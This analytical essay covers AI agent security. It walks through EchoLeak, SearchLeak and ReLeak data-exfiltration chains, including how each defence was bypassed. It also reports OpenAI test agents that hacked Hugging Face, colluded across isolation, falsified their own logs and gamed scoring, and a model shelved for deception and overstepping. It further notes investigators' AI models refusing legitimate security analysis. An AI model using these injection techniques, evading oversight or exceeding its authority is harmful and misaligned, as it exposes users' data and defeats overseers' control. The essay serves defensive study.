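EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example of how vendors repair such flaws. Copilot works across Microsoft's Office applications and can read an employee's email and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs built a working attack and reported it privately to Microsoft.

The attacker sends the employee one email. Later, when the employee asks Copilot a question, it retrieves the email along with internal documents. The injected instructions make Copilot put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker. *EchoLeak* lists three defences that the attack had to get past:

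| Defence | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that screens incoming text for injections | The email read like an ordinary business request to its recipient |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | The link used a format that the filter didn't recognise |
| A browser rule that loads images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service fetched the outside address on the attacker's behalf |

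Only the classifier depended on a trained model. The link filter and the browser rule were ordinary code, and they failed because they had gaps. A deterministic control helps only if it covers every route by which data can leave the system.

Microsoft began repairs in April, deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs released its research. The fix took about four months, but customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

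According to *EchoLeak*, Microsoft changed Copilot to strip embedded images and links in the overlooked format from outside content. It also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. These changes blocked known parts of the attack, but the model still had no reliable way to tell an outsider's instructions from an employee's, which was the underlying cause.

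*EchoLeak* calls the flaw the first known case of prompt injection leading to actual data theft from a production system, but Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. His view better fits the history of these attacks, although most of the earlier ones he describes needed the user to click a link.

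### The Copilot flaws that followed

Researchers continued to find ways to steal data through Microsoft's assistants.

| Flaw | What the victim had to do | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Click a link | January 2026, after a report in August 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Click a link | Announced by June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Open a malicious link | Announced by August 2026 |
| ReLeak (three attacks) | Use Copilot as normal | Between 17 September and 15 November 2026 |

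SearchLeak closely resembled EchoLeak. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the attacker's instructions were in a link to Copilot's search page. Copilot again put private data into an image address, and an approved Microsoft service, this time Bing, again fetched it. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image.

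TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that CoSnitch also altered the assistant's stored memory. The security company Cato Networks made the most recent disclosure, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), on 3 December 2026. As with EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send an email. Depending on the version of the attack, the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The code ran in a sandbox that should have blocked outgoing traffic but failed to do so.

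The researchers who found both EchoLeak and ReLeak concluded that "too little progress has been made" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Cato sells AI security products and benefits from that conclusion, but the sequence of flaws supports it. Microsoft's repairs blocked individual attacks but left the class of flaw open, so they don't meet the second criterion for a mature method. Researchers have studied Copilot unusually closely, so the sequence doesn't show that it is less secure than its competitors. None of the reports on EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak describes an attack on a real customer.

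### Vulnerability numbers, bounties and reporting duties

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue gives each publicly known security flaw it lists a CVE number. EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711. For installed software, the entry usually lists the versions to replace. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* has only a dash where the version number would go. Customers can learn from the entry that the flaw existed, but with no version to check, they must trust Microsoft that the repair works.

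The numbers also group related flaws poorly. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records that Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a general category for injection. Microsoft filed SearchLeak under a different category, for failing to neutralise special elements in a command. MITRE's list of weaknesses has had a separate entry for prompt injection since 2024, but counting only the flaws under that entry would miss both. Severity scores are inconsistent too. Intruder displays both 9.3 and 7.5 out of 10 for EchoLeak, and Microsoft called SearchLeak critical although its score of 6.5 counts as medium. Some organisations have asked NIST to create a similar catalogue of AI vulnerabilities.

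Vendors encourage private reports through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. Each vendor decides which flaws qualify. Google's AI bounty programme, launched in October 2025, pays for attacks that leak a user's data or take actions in their account, but not for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content. This directs researchers towards attacks that harm users. It also rewards them for each new attack, which suits a vendor that can block individual attacks but not the whole class.

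From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe security incidents. The Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of the vulnerability or incident and send details within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of having a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident.

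These duties would probably not have applied to the Copilot flaws, even if the researchers had found them later, because there was no evidence that anyone had exploited them. The Act may also exclude a service that runs entirely on a vendor's servers and is not part of a product. A company that builds an email assistant only for its own staff has no product on the market, so it has no duty to report under the Act.

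### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had unintentionally included some impossible tasks in the test.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the independent evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scoring worked.

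OpenAI's monitoring had detected suspicious network activity before the break-in. On 27 June its staff traced the activity to an earlier run of the test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, restricted access to it and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

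According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion, but the AI models its security team tried to use to investigate it refused to analyse the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July.

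The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Developers should therefore store logs where an agent can't change them. There was also so much evidence that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI later ran the review system from its products on some of the records, and the system flagged many dangerous actions. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the records after it knew what had happened.

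OpenAI acknowledged in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company said it was hardening its research infrastructure, adding monitoring and centralising its incident response.

### Incident procedures that assume an attacker

Hugging Face could treat the break-in as an ordinary intrusion by an outsider. OpenAI's position was more unusual because the break-in came from its own test. Its staff had traced the June alert to a known evaluation, which is often a reason to close a case in ordinary security work.

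Anthropic had described a similar mismatch to NIST four months before the break-in. NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, defines an incident as something that endangers data or systems "without lawful authority", and each of its seven examples begins with an attacker. Anthropic's counterexample is a user who asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and from a certain person. The user means only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes every email that meets either condition. The agent had permission to delete email and nobody attacked it, so the loss doesn't clearly fit the guide's definition. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Microsoft also told NIST that the existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

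OpenAI's agents went further than this example by exploiting software flaws and using other people's credentials. Their actions arguably meet NIST's definition, but the agents aren't the kind of attacker the procedures were written for. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar difficulty, because it treats a vulnerability as actively exploited when a malicious actor has used it, and it is unclear whether an agent trying to pass a test would count as one.

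The difference also affects the repair. After an outside attack, responders close the route and lock the attacker out. OpenAI closed one route in early July, but the agents found another within days. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

NIST has started to address the gap. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the agency's May workshop, proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. It lists prompt injection in the first category and gaming a test in the second, and NIST plans separate guidance for each. The July incident would need both, because agents trying to game a test also compromised the infrastructure OpenAI used to run it.

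## How far deployment runs ahead of security analysis

Monitoring and repair matter most when little analysis came before release. Security practitioners often treat three problems as one when they complain that companies deploy AI applications faster than anyone can secure them. Some organisations release or adopt applications that nobody has reviewed. Others review a product carefully, but outsiders still publish a successful attack within hours of its launch. Standards bodies often finish their guidance after the products it covers are on sale.

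These problems need different remedies. An organisation that skips security reviews can start doing them, but a company whose product fails on its first day despite a review may need better defences or a product that does less.

### Who checks AI tools before using them

The broadest international figures come from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, written with the consultancy Accenture. In it, 64% of respondents said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them, up from 37% the year before. The 64% is made up of 40% whose organisations review their tools periodically and 24% whose organisations check them once.

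The 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included senior executives, academics and security leaders, according to AB magazine. They probably pay more attention to security than most managers do. Different people may also have answered in different years, so the near doubling is less certain than it looks. The question is also easy to answer yes to, because a company that sends every supplier a questionnaire has a process, even if nobody ever tries to attack the tool.

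A UK government survey with a random sample, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), produced a much lower figure. The research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses for the UK's technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

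Some businesses in that group had not adopted any AI yet, so they had nothing to secure. But businesses with AI security practices made up about 7% of all businesses (0.24 × 31%), while 21% had already adopted AI tools. Even if every business with security practices used AI, only about 35% of AI users would have had them.

The two surveys cover different organisations, so their results are compatible. Most UK businesses are very small, and few of them test any of their software. In the previous 12 months, only 13% of businesses in the UK survey had carried out penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Much of the apparent gap in AI security therefore reflects a general gap in small companies' security. Neither survey shows whether organisations that check their AI tools look for prompt injection.

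Companies that sell AI security products also publish surveys, but these are weak evidence. The vendor benefits if readers conclude that they need its product, and it chooses the questions, the respondents and which answers to publish. The respondents may be its own customers or volunteers from an online panel. A question about "AI security incidents" could cover anything from stolen customer records to an employee pasting a memo into a chatbot. The World Economic Forum's figures also call for some caution because Accenture sells security services, although a finding that far more organisations now check their tools would not obviously help it sell them.

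### What developers test

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the code and documentation of 157 popular open-source agent projects. It found ordinary software tests in 137 (87%) and tests related to security or safety in 95 (61%). Only eight (5%) had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks, although OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk.

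Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on the host computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation control and 103 had a sandbox or other isolation. But agents often have several routes to the same action, and an action that needs the user's approval in an interactive session may go ahead without it in an automatic mode. Dai and colleagues present such cases as candidates for review, not confirmed flaws, but a developer who never attacks the application is unlikely to find out which are real.

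The researchers could count only what was in public repositories. Some developers may test privately, and a test file doesn't prove the test is any good. Still, the difference between 95 projects and eight is large enough to suggest that most developers check whether their controls work as written but not whether an attacker can get around them.

Even a short security review can be worthwhile. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), 20 AI researchers spent two weeks probing agents in a live laboratory environment and found at least ten significant security breaches. The agents had access to email and a shared chat server, much as an office assistant would.

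### Attacks within hours of release

OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas did have a security review before release. Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode, in which a model opens pages, clicks and types for the user. The table below compares its early history with that of Comet, a competing browser from Perplexity, and that of OpenClaw.

| Date | Product | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | Comet | Brave, a rival browser company, finds that attackers can hide instructions in images that Comet reads from screenshots |
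| 21 October 2025 | Atlas | OpenAI releases the browser, and researchers demonstrate prompt injections the same day |
| 22 October 2025 | Atlas | OpenAI's security chief describes its defences |
| 22 December 2025 | Atlas | OpenAI announces a security update against attacks that it found itself |
| 27 January to 1 February 2026 | OpenClaw | Researchers find more than 230 malicious skills, within weeks of the marketplace opening |

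*ChatGPT Atlas exploited with simple Google Docs tricks* (Gülen, 2025) describes one of the launch-day demonstrations, in which a few words in a Google Doc made Atlas carry out commands its user had not authorised. In another early attack, buttons on a web page made the agent overwrite the user's clipboard with a malicious link, which the user might later paste into the browser.

OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, responded that the company had done "extensive red-teaming", trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added overlapping safeguards. He also called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). Outsiders could not easily judge how thorough the review had been. Willison complained that the launch announcement mostly referred readers to a July document about an earlier agent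 (2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*).

The attacks can't have surprised OpenAI. Its own statement shows that it knew its defences were incomplete, and it released Atlas with a weakness that it had looked for and could not remove. Brave had also already exposed a flaw in Comet that let attackers hide commands in web pages, as Nolan notes. It did not publish the other Comet flaw, the screenshot one, which PPC Land dates to 1 October, until the day Atlas launched.

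OpenAI kept looking for prompt injection attacks after it released ChatGPT Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. Like other adaptive attackers, this model revises its text after each attempt, but it tests the text on a simulator that returns the browser agent's predicted reasoning and actions. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

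It found strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported. In OpenAI's example, an attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asks Atlas to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against the attacks it had found and strengthened the surrounding safeguards.

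These discoveries are better evidence of a gap than the launch-day demonstrations, some of which may have worked only once or done little harm. They show that a well-funded review had missed a whole class of attack, which remained possible in a product people had been using for up to two months. OpenAI did not report that anyone had used such an attack.

In the same post, OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it was optimistic that finding attacks early and responding quickly could keep reducing the risk. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether this is right. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

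The OpenClaw case is closer to the unreviewed tools in the surveys, because criminals could reach users without passing a review. The marketplace could at least add the missing check by scanning skills, whereas OpenAI had already reviewed Atlas.

### Guidance that follows the products

Agents were available before much of the guidance on them. Rehberger attacked Anthropic's computer-use agent in 2024, and OWASP began publishing documents on agents in February 2025. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications appeared that December, about two months after Atlas and five months after OpenAI's earlier browser agent. Detailed controls are further behind, since NIST still had no draft overlay for agents in December 2026.

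The delay probably made little difference to the developers of Atlas. Greshake and colleagues had described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and OpenAI itself named the attack as a risk. Guidance published a year earlier could have recommended testing for injection and limiting the agent's access, but it could not have provided a complete defence.

Late standards do more harm to customers. A company choosing an email assistant can't ask vendors to prove that they meet NIST's controls for agents, and the vendors' own test results are hard to compare. Some delay is unavoidable, since people who write standards might require the wrong things if they haven't seen how products work and fail.

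### Why developers release with known gaps

The most detailed evidence on causes comes from interviews with developers. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, spoke to 35 people at IBM who were building agents for different product teams. The developers described these obstacles to reducing risk:

| Obstacle | Developers who raised it |
|---|---|
| Engineering cost of adding and maintaining controls | 22 |
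| Limited responsibility for parts that other teams built, or for risks outside their role | 15 |
| Loss of performance or usefulness | 12 |
| Competing business priorities | 10 |
| Time pressure | 9 |

The loss of usefulness is hard to avoid because many of the controls work by restricting the agent. One developer said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product is. CaMeL's results on open-ended tasks are an extreme example of this loss.

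Commentators often blame competition. Atlas put OpenAI in more direct competition with Google, Microsoft and Perplexity, and the World Economic Forum says that the drive for new AI features often outpaces security. In the interviews, some developers mentioned schedules and business priorities, which supports this explanation indirectly, but the interviews don't show that competition led any particular company to release a product before finishing its security review.

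Model updates add to the time pressure. Some of the IBM developers put off safeguards because their products or models changed faster than they could evaluate and integrate new protections. An update can also add features that the threat model does not cover. If the email assistant's vendor switches to a model that reads images, for example, an attacker gains another place to hide instructions, even though the company has not changed its code.

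Few people have experience securing agents. Nine of the developers described the field as too new for established practices or expertise, and one said "there's no one ready to take the responsibility". *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents have outgrown the expertise of typical developers as well as users. It recommends ready-made protections, such as hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call, so that safety doesn't depend on each developer understanding prompt injection. The shortage is worse in small companies. In the UK survey, only 3% of the people responsible for security at businesses with fewer than ten employees had a specialist IT role.

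Finally, the people who could reduce a risk are often not the ones it would harm. One IBM developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which introduced a vulnerability. Fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the developer's team had to work around it. The penetration-testing paper describes developers leaving security to the model, by writing vague prompts, or to users who can't fully assess the risks.

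OpenAI's advice to Atlas users also makes them responsible for part of the security work. The company suggests staying logged out of websites where possible, checking each confirmation request carefully and avoiding broad instructions such as telling the agent to deal with one's email. The advice is sensible, but users who follow it lose some of the convenience for which they might want an agent. Users who ignore it put their own data at risk, not OpenAI's.

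Teams elsewhere may do less than the developers interviewed, because IBM has an AI ethics board and Lee and colleagues chose developers who had already worked on reducing agent risks. The counts show how often a subject came up, not how much it influenced decisions. The interviews also contain some evidence that developers were not simply neglecting risks. Some gave a risk higher priority because they did not know how to fix it, and one put leaks of proprietary data near the top of the list for this reason.

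### Releases and purchases put on hold

Companies do sometimes delay or cancel a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

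The decision shows that internal tests can stop a release at a company with strong commercial reasons to proceed. It is weaker evidence that security analysis keeps up with deployment, because the reported reasons concerned the model's own conduct rather than its resistance to attackers. The two are related, since a model that exceeds its instructions could send the wrong document without any prompt injection. But a model could pass these tests and still follow instructions planted in a stranger's email.

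Cancelling the release may also have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also paused training new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that this pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by some weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had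 just said it did not need to slow down, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI therefore accepted a delay that its main rival did not, which suggests that competition does not always determine when a model is released.

Outside testing before release is another sign of caution. OpenAI says it has worked with third parties to harden Atlas since before launch. But such testing usually covers the vendor's own product, so a developer who builds an email assistant on a well-tested model still has to test the assistant.

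Some customers are holding back too. Ipsos also interviewed 44 organisations for the UK survey, and one small business in utilities or production called its adoption of AI "a slow burn process". Its only AI tool was a tightly restricted chatbot on its website. Others were delaying adoption because they wanted stronger regulation or, in the case of a large travel company, a standard framework set by the government. The survey can't show how common this is, because it did not report why the 19% of businesses that might adopt AI had no plans to.

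## The argument that nobody yet knows how to build secure AI systems

Some well-known security practitioners agree with the customers who are holding back. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." He was commenting on a demonstration by Michael Bargury, who hid text in a document and shared it to a victim's Google Drive. When the victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, the hidden text made it search the Drive for access keys and put them into an image address, which sent them to the attacker. Schneier added that, as far as he could tell, most developers were pretending the problem did not exist.

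Willison has warned about prompt injection since he named it in 2022. In March 2026 he wrote that he remained unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they are non-deterministic. By June he thought vendors' training had made attacks much harder, but he still advised against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff argues that guardrails, the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, do not work. He summarises the problem as "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks, and worked with Nasr and colleagues on their test of 12 defences. Poireault reported that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem.

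Vendors now say similar things. Mick McNeil, who heads Deliverance AI, said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

### Three versions of the claim

These statements are all about the security of AI, which Schneier (2026), in *AI Security*, distinguishes from using AI for security and from protecting people from AI. But the claims differ in strength, because McNeil was talking about detection, Schulhoff about models and Schneier about whole systems.

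The most pessimistic version is that nobody can ever secure these systems. The Economist came close to it in a September 2025 article headlined "Why AI systems might never be secure", which Willison (2025) discussed in a post of the same name. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) seem undecided in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*. They call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" in one paragraph, and in the next they write that they "honestly don't know if it's possible" to build a model immune to it. The think tank FDD (2026) told NIST that fully removing injections "may be impossible".

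None of them offers a proof, and their arguments are about how current models work. Anthropic, which sells such models, went further in its March 2026 comments to NIST, writing that "no model will ever be perfectly robust to all adversarial inputs". It concluded that developers should use the environment in which an agent runs to limit the damage. A system can therefore be secure enough for its purpose even if some attacks on its model succeed.

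A more moderate version of the argument is that nobody yet has a method for securing general-purpose agents. Schneier's sentence from 2025 fits this version. So do Fogel's remarks, because he described what defenders must do until models and the software around them can enforce privileges. Some of the industry agrees. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies support, calls prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness" and the field of agent security "still nascent" in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026).

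The mildest version is that good methods exist but developers do not apply them. Schulhoff holds this view about most companies, despite his title. He writes that most of the prompt injection vulnerabilities he sees come from poor ordinary security practice, such as running untrusted code without a sandbox. He guesses, without survey data, that in 99% of deployments developers need not worry about the model's robustness, because a successful attack could not hurt anyone. His main exception is an assistant that reads and sends email.

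Two incidents that Willison describes support this version:

- Hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to their own email addresses. Willison thinks this hardly counts as prompt injection, since Meta had given the assistant the power to bypass the account recovery process.
- The makers of Cline, a programming agent, used another agent to sort incoming bug reports and let it run commands. A researcher found that an injection in a report's title could reach the process that published new versions, because the two shared stored files. Cline's makers were slow to act on his warning, and an attacker used the flaw to publish a tampered version.

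Familiar measures would have prevented both. But poor practice can't be the whole explanation, because EchoLeak got past three separate defences at a company with a large security staff.

The same person can hold different versions of this argument about different applications. Schneier wrote that no agent is secure, but *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) argues that understanding the sequence of an attack gives defenders a set of countermeasures. The paper describes injection as the first of seven stages. Later stages include gaining privileges, persisting in the system and spreading to others.

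### The argument in four premises

The moderate version has the most support among these practitioners. It rests on four premises:

1. Models do not separate instructions from data.
2. No defence inside the model withstands a determined attacker who adapts to it.
3. Useful agents need both untrusted content and real privileges.
4. A mature method would give grounds for confidence despite all this, and no existing method does.

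If these are all true, nobody yet has a mature method for securing useful agents.

The first three premises are that attackers can inject instructions, that some will succeed, and that their success will do damage. These aren't enough to establish the conclusion, because security engineers have solved similar problems before. Hardy's compiler, for example, could also be tricked into misusing its access, and he found a remedy. Most of the dispute is therefore about the last premise, which comes close to stating the conclusion and needs its own evidence.

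### People are confusable too

Few people dispute that models mix instructions and data, since a model receives both as one sequence of tokens. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an earlier essay by Schneier and Raghavan, describes the same problem as the lack of any mechanism to mark which tokens have which privileges.

The objection is that people have the same weakness. An accounts clerk hears the manager and the fraudster over the same telephone, yet companies still let clerks make payments. In the 2025 essay, Schneier and Raghavan wrote that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". One reader replied that shops, hospitals and governments are built on people and are fairly reliable in many countries.

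In their later essay, Schneier and Raghavan write that a drive-through worker would not hand over the contents of the cash drawer just because a customer asked for it along with a burger. They credit the worker's instincts, social norms, workplace procedures and a reflex to stop when something feels wrong. These defences sometimes fail, as when a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. But Schneier and Raghavan consider current models "far more gullible than people".

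That is not true of every task. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid developers reviewed a programming agent's requests for permission. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, whereas Anthropic's auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and people may be more careful with their own computers than in a paid study. Even so, the large gap suggests that approval by a tired human is a weak safeguard.

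AI agents differ from people in other ways that matter for security. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the comments that the AI company Perplexity sent to NIST, points out that computer security assumes that most users act in good faith, that the prospect of punishment deters many of the rest, and that people work slowly enough to limit the damage. Agents act at machine speed and have no career to lose. An attacker can also practise on a copy of an email assistant, which is impossible with a human clerk.

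Organisations also accept that staff can be fooled, so they require a second signature on large payments and call suppliers back before changing their bank details. Developers can impose similar checks on an agent. The objection therefore doesn't refute the premise, but it shows that a system can be acceptably secure even if one of its components can be confused.

Future models might separate instructions from data better. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and Li and colleagues describe research that gives the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside data different embeddings. An attacker can imitate the writing style of a trusted role but could not reproduce its embeddings by typing. The model would still have to learn from examples how to treat each kind of text, so this would not provide the certainty of a parameterised query. Li and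 colleagues call the approach promising but conclude that defences inside the model can't provide reliable protection on their own.

### Attacks fail more often than they used to

The evidence that determined attackers get past defences comes mainly from adaptive tests. Attacks in these tests broke 12 published defences in 2025 and succeeded in most of the coding scenarios in Anthropic's tests in 2026. The objection is that attack success rates have fallen steeply, so the premise that determined attackers can get past every defence may soon be out of date.

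A public challenge in 2026 supports the objection. Willison reports that Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The defence took little effort to set up, since the assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of things it must never do in response to an email. The company's email assistant faces the same kind of attack.

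Willison was impressed but noted that 6,000 failures do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. By the usual rule of thumb, they imply that similar attempts would succeed at most about 3 times in 6,000, or 0.05% of the time. That limit does not apply to an attacker who trains software against the same model, the kind of attacker that did so well in the coding tests.

Schulhoff offers a different reason to doubt that defences will ever catch up. He puts the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 at a one followed by a million zeroes. Suppose only one prompt in a billion were an attack. A guardrail that stopped 99% of the attacks would still miss

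10^1,000,000 × 10^−9 × 10^−2 = 10^999,989

of them. This shows why nobody can test every prompt, but it doesn't show that attackers will win. A database also accepts an astronomical number of inputs, and a parameterised query handles all of them safely. What matters is how hard it is to find an attack that works, and the adaptive tests are much better evidence about that than the count.

Tests of prompt injection also leave out attacks that contain no injected instruction. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes a study of files that companies publish on their websites for language models to read. On 120 sites, these files pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and put harmless test code there. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company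 had run it, and a few dozen more followed. The programs that ran the code included the agents Claude, Codex and Hermes.

The companies had written the files themselves, without malice, so training a model to ignore hostile instructions would not have helped. An agent could become very good at resisting prompt injection and still be easy to attack in this way. Schneier commented that coding agents are "not yet trustworthy".

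The published evidence supports the premise, since every in-model defence tested against a strong adaptive attacker has let some attacks through. The premise is weaker as a prediction, because models are improving quickly and nobody has shown that the improvement must stop.

### Restrictive designs give real guarantees

Schneier and Raghavan argue that agents "must observe untrusted sources to be useful", so the access that makes an agent valuable also exposes it to attack. If that is right, developers can't avoid the problem by keeping untrusted content away from privileged tools.

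CaMeL is the best counterexample. It lets an assistant use an outsider's text without letting that text add any tool calls, even through attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Schulhoff had argued that CaMeL fails when a task needs permission both to read and to send email, but in February 2026 he added a note saying that he had mischaracterised the system and that the attack he described does not work against it.

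Simpler restrictions have also reached ordinary users. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the outgoing network requests that an attacker could use to steal data. With the mode on, an injection can still distort an answer. Willison approved of the mode because its limits are deterministic and no model decides when they apply. He also concluded that ChatGPT without it does not robustly protect data from a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" and that it removed some functionality.

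These guarantees depend on limiting what the agent can do. Li and colleagues note that designs like CaMeL require someone to define the legitimate sequences of actions in advance, which remains unsolved for agents that accept any request. Schneier and Raghavan describe a trade-off in which an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. Their drive-through agent would be fast and secure because its developers would train it only on food orders and have it pass everything else to a manager. A smart and secure agent would be slow because it would have to check everything.

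They present this trade-off as probable but do not derive it. It matches the measurements so far, since CaMeL completed most tasks that it could plan in advance and none on the benchmark where every task required replanning. The premise is therefore true of an assistant that can "deal with everything in my inbox" and false of many narrower applications. The conclusion holds only for general-purpose agents, and people who repeat Schneier's sentence without that limit overstate the case.

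### No complex software is perfectly secure

Browsers and operating systems need security fixes every month, but people don't say the industry doesn't know how to build a browser. Li and colleagues write that computer security in general has "no perfect solutions, only tradeoffs". On this view, sceptics hold AI applications to a standard that no software meets.

That would be a good reply to someone who demanded perfection, but a mature method needs only repeatable analysis, fixes that close a class of flaw, and tests that predict results in use. Developers of conventional software often fall short of this too, but they know how to repair many flaws properly. Schulhoff claims that developers can be 99.99% sure an ordinary bug is gone after they fix it, and 99.99% sure a flaw in a model is still there after they try to fix it. The numbers are rhetorical, but some real cases fit his description.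 In 2026 Håkon Måløy found that instructions hidden in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy them into new documents, from which they could spread further. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before he published, and Willison reports that no mitigation covered the whole class of attack.

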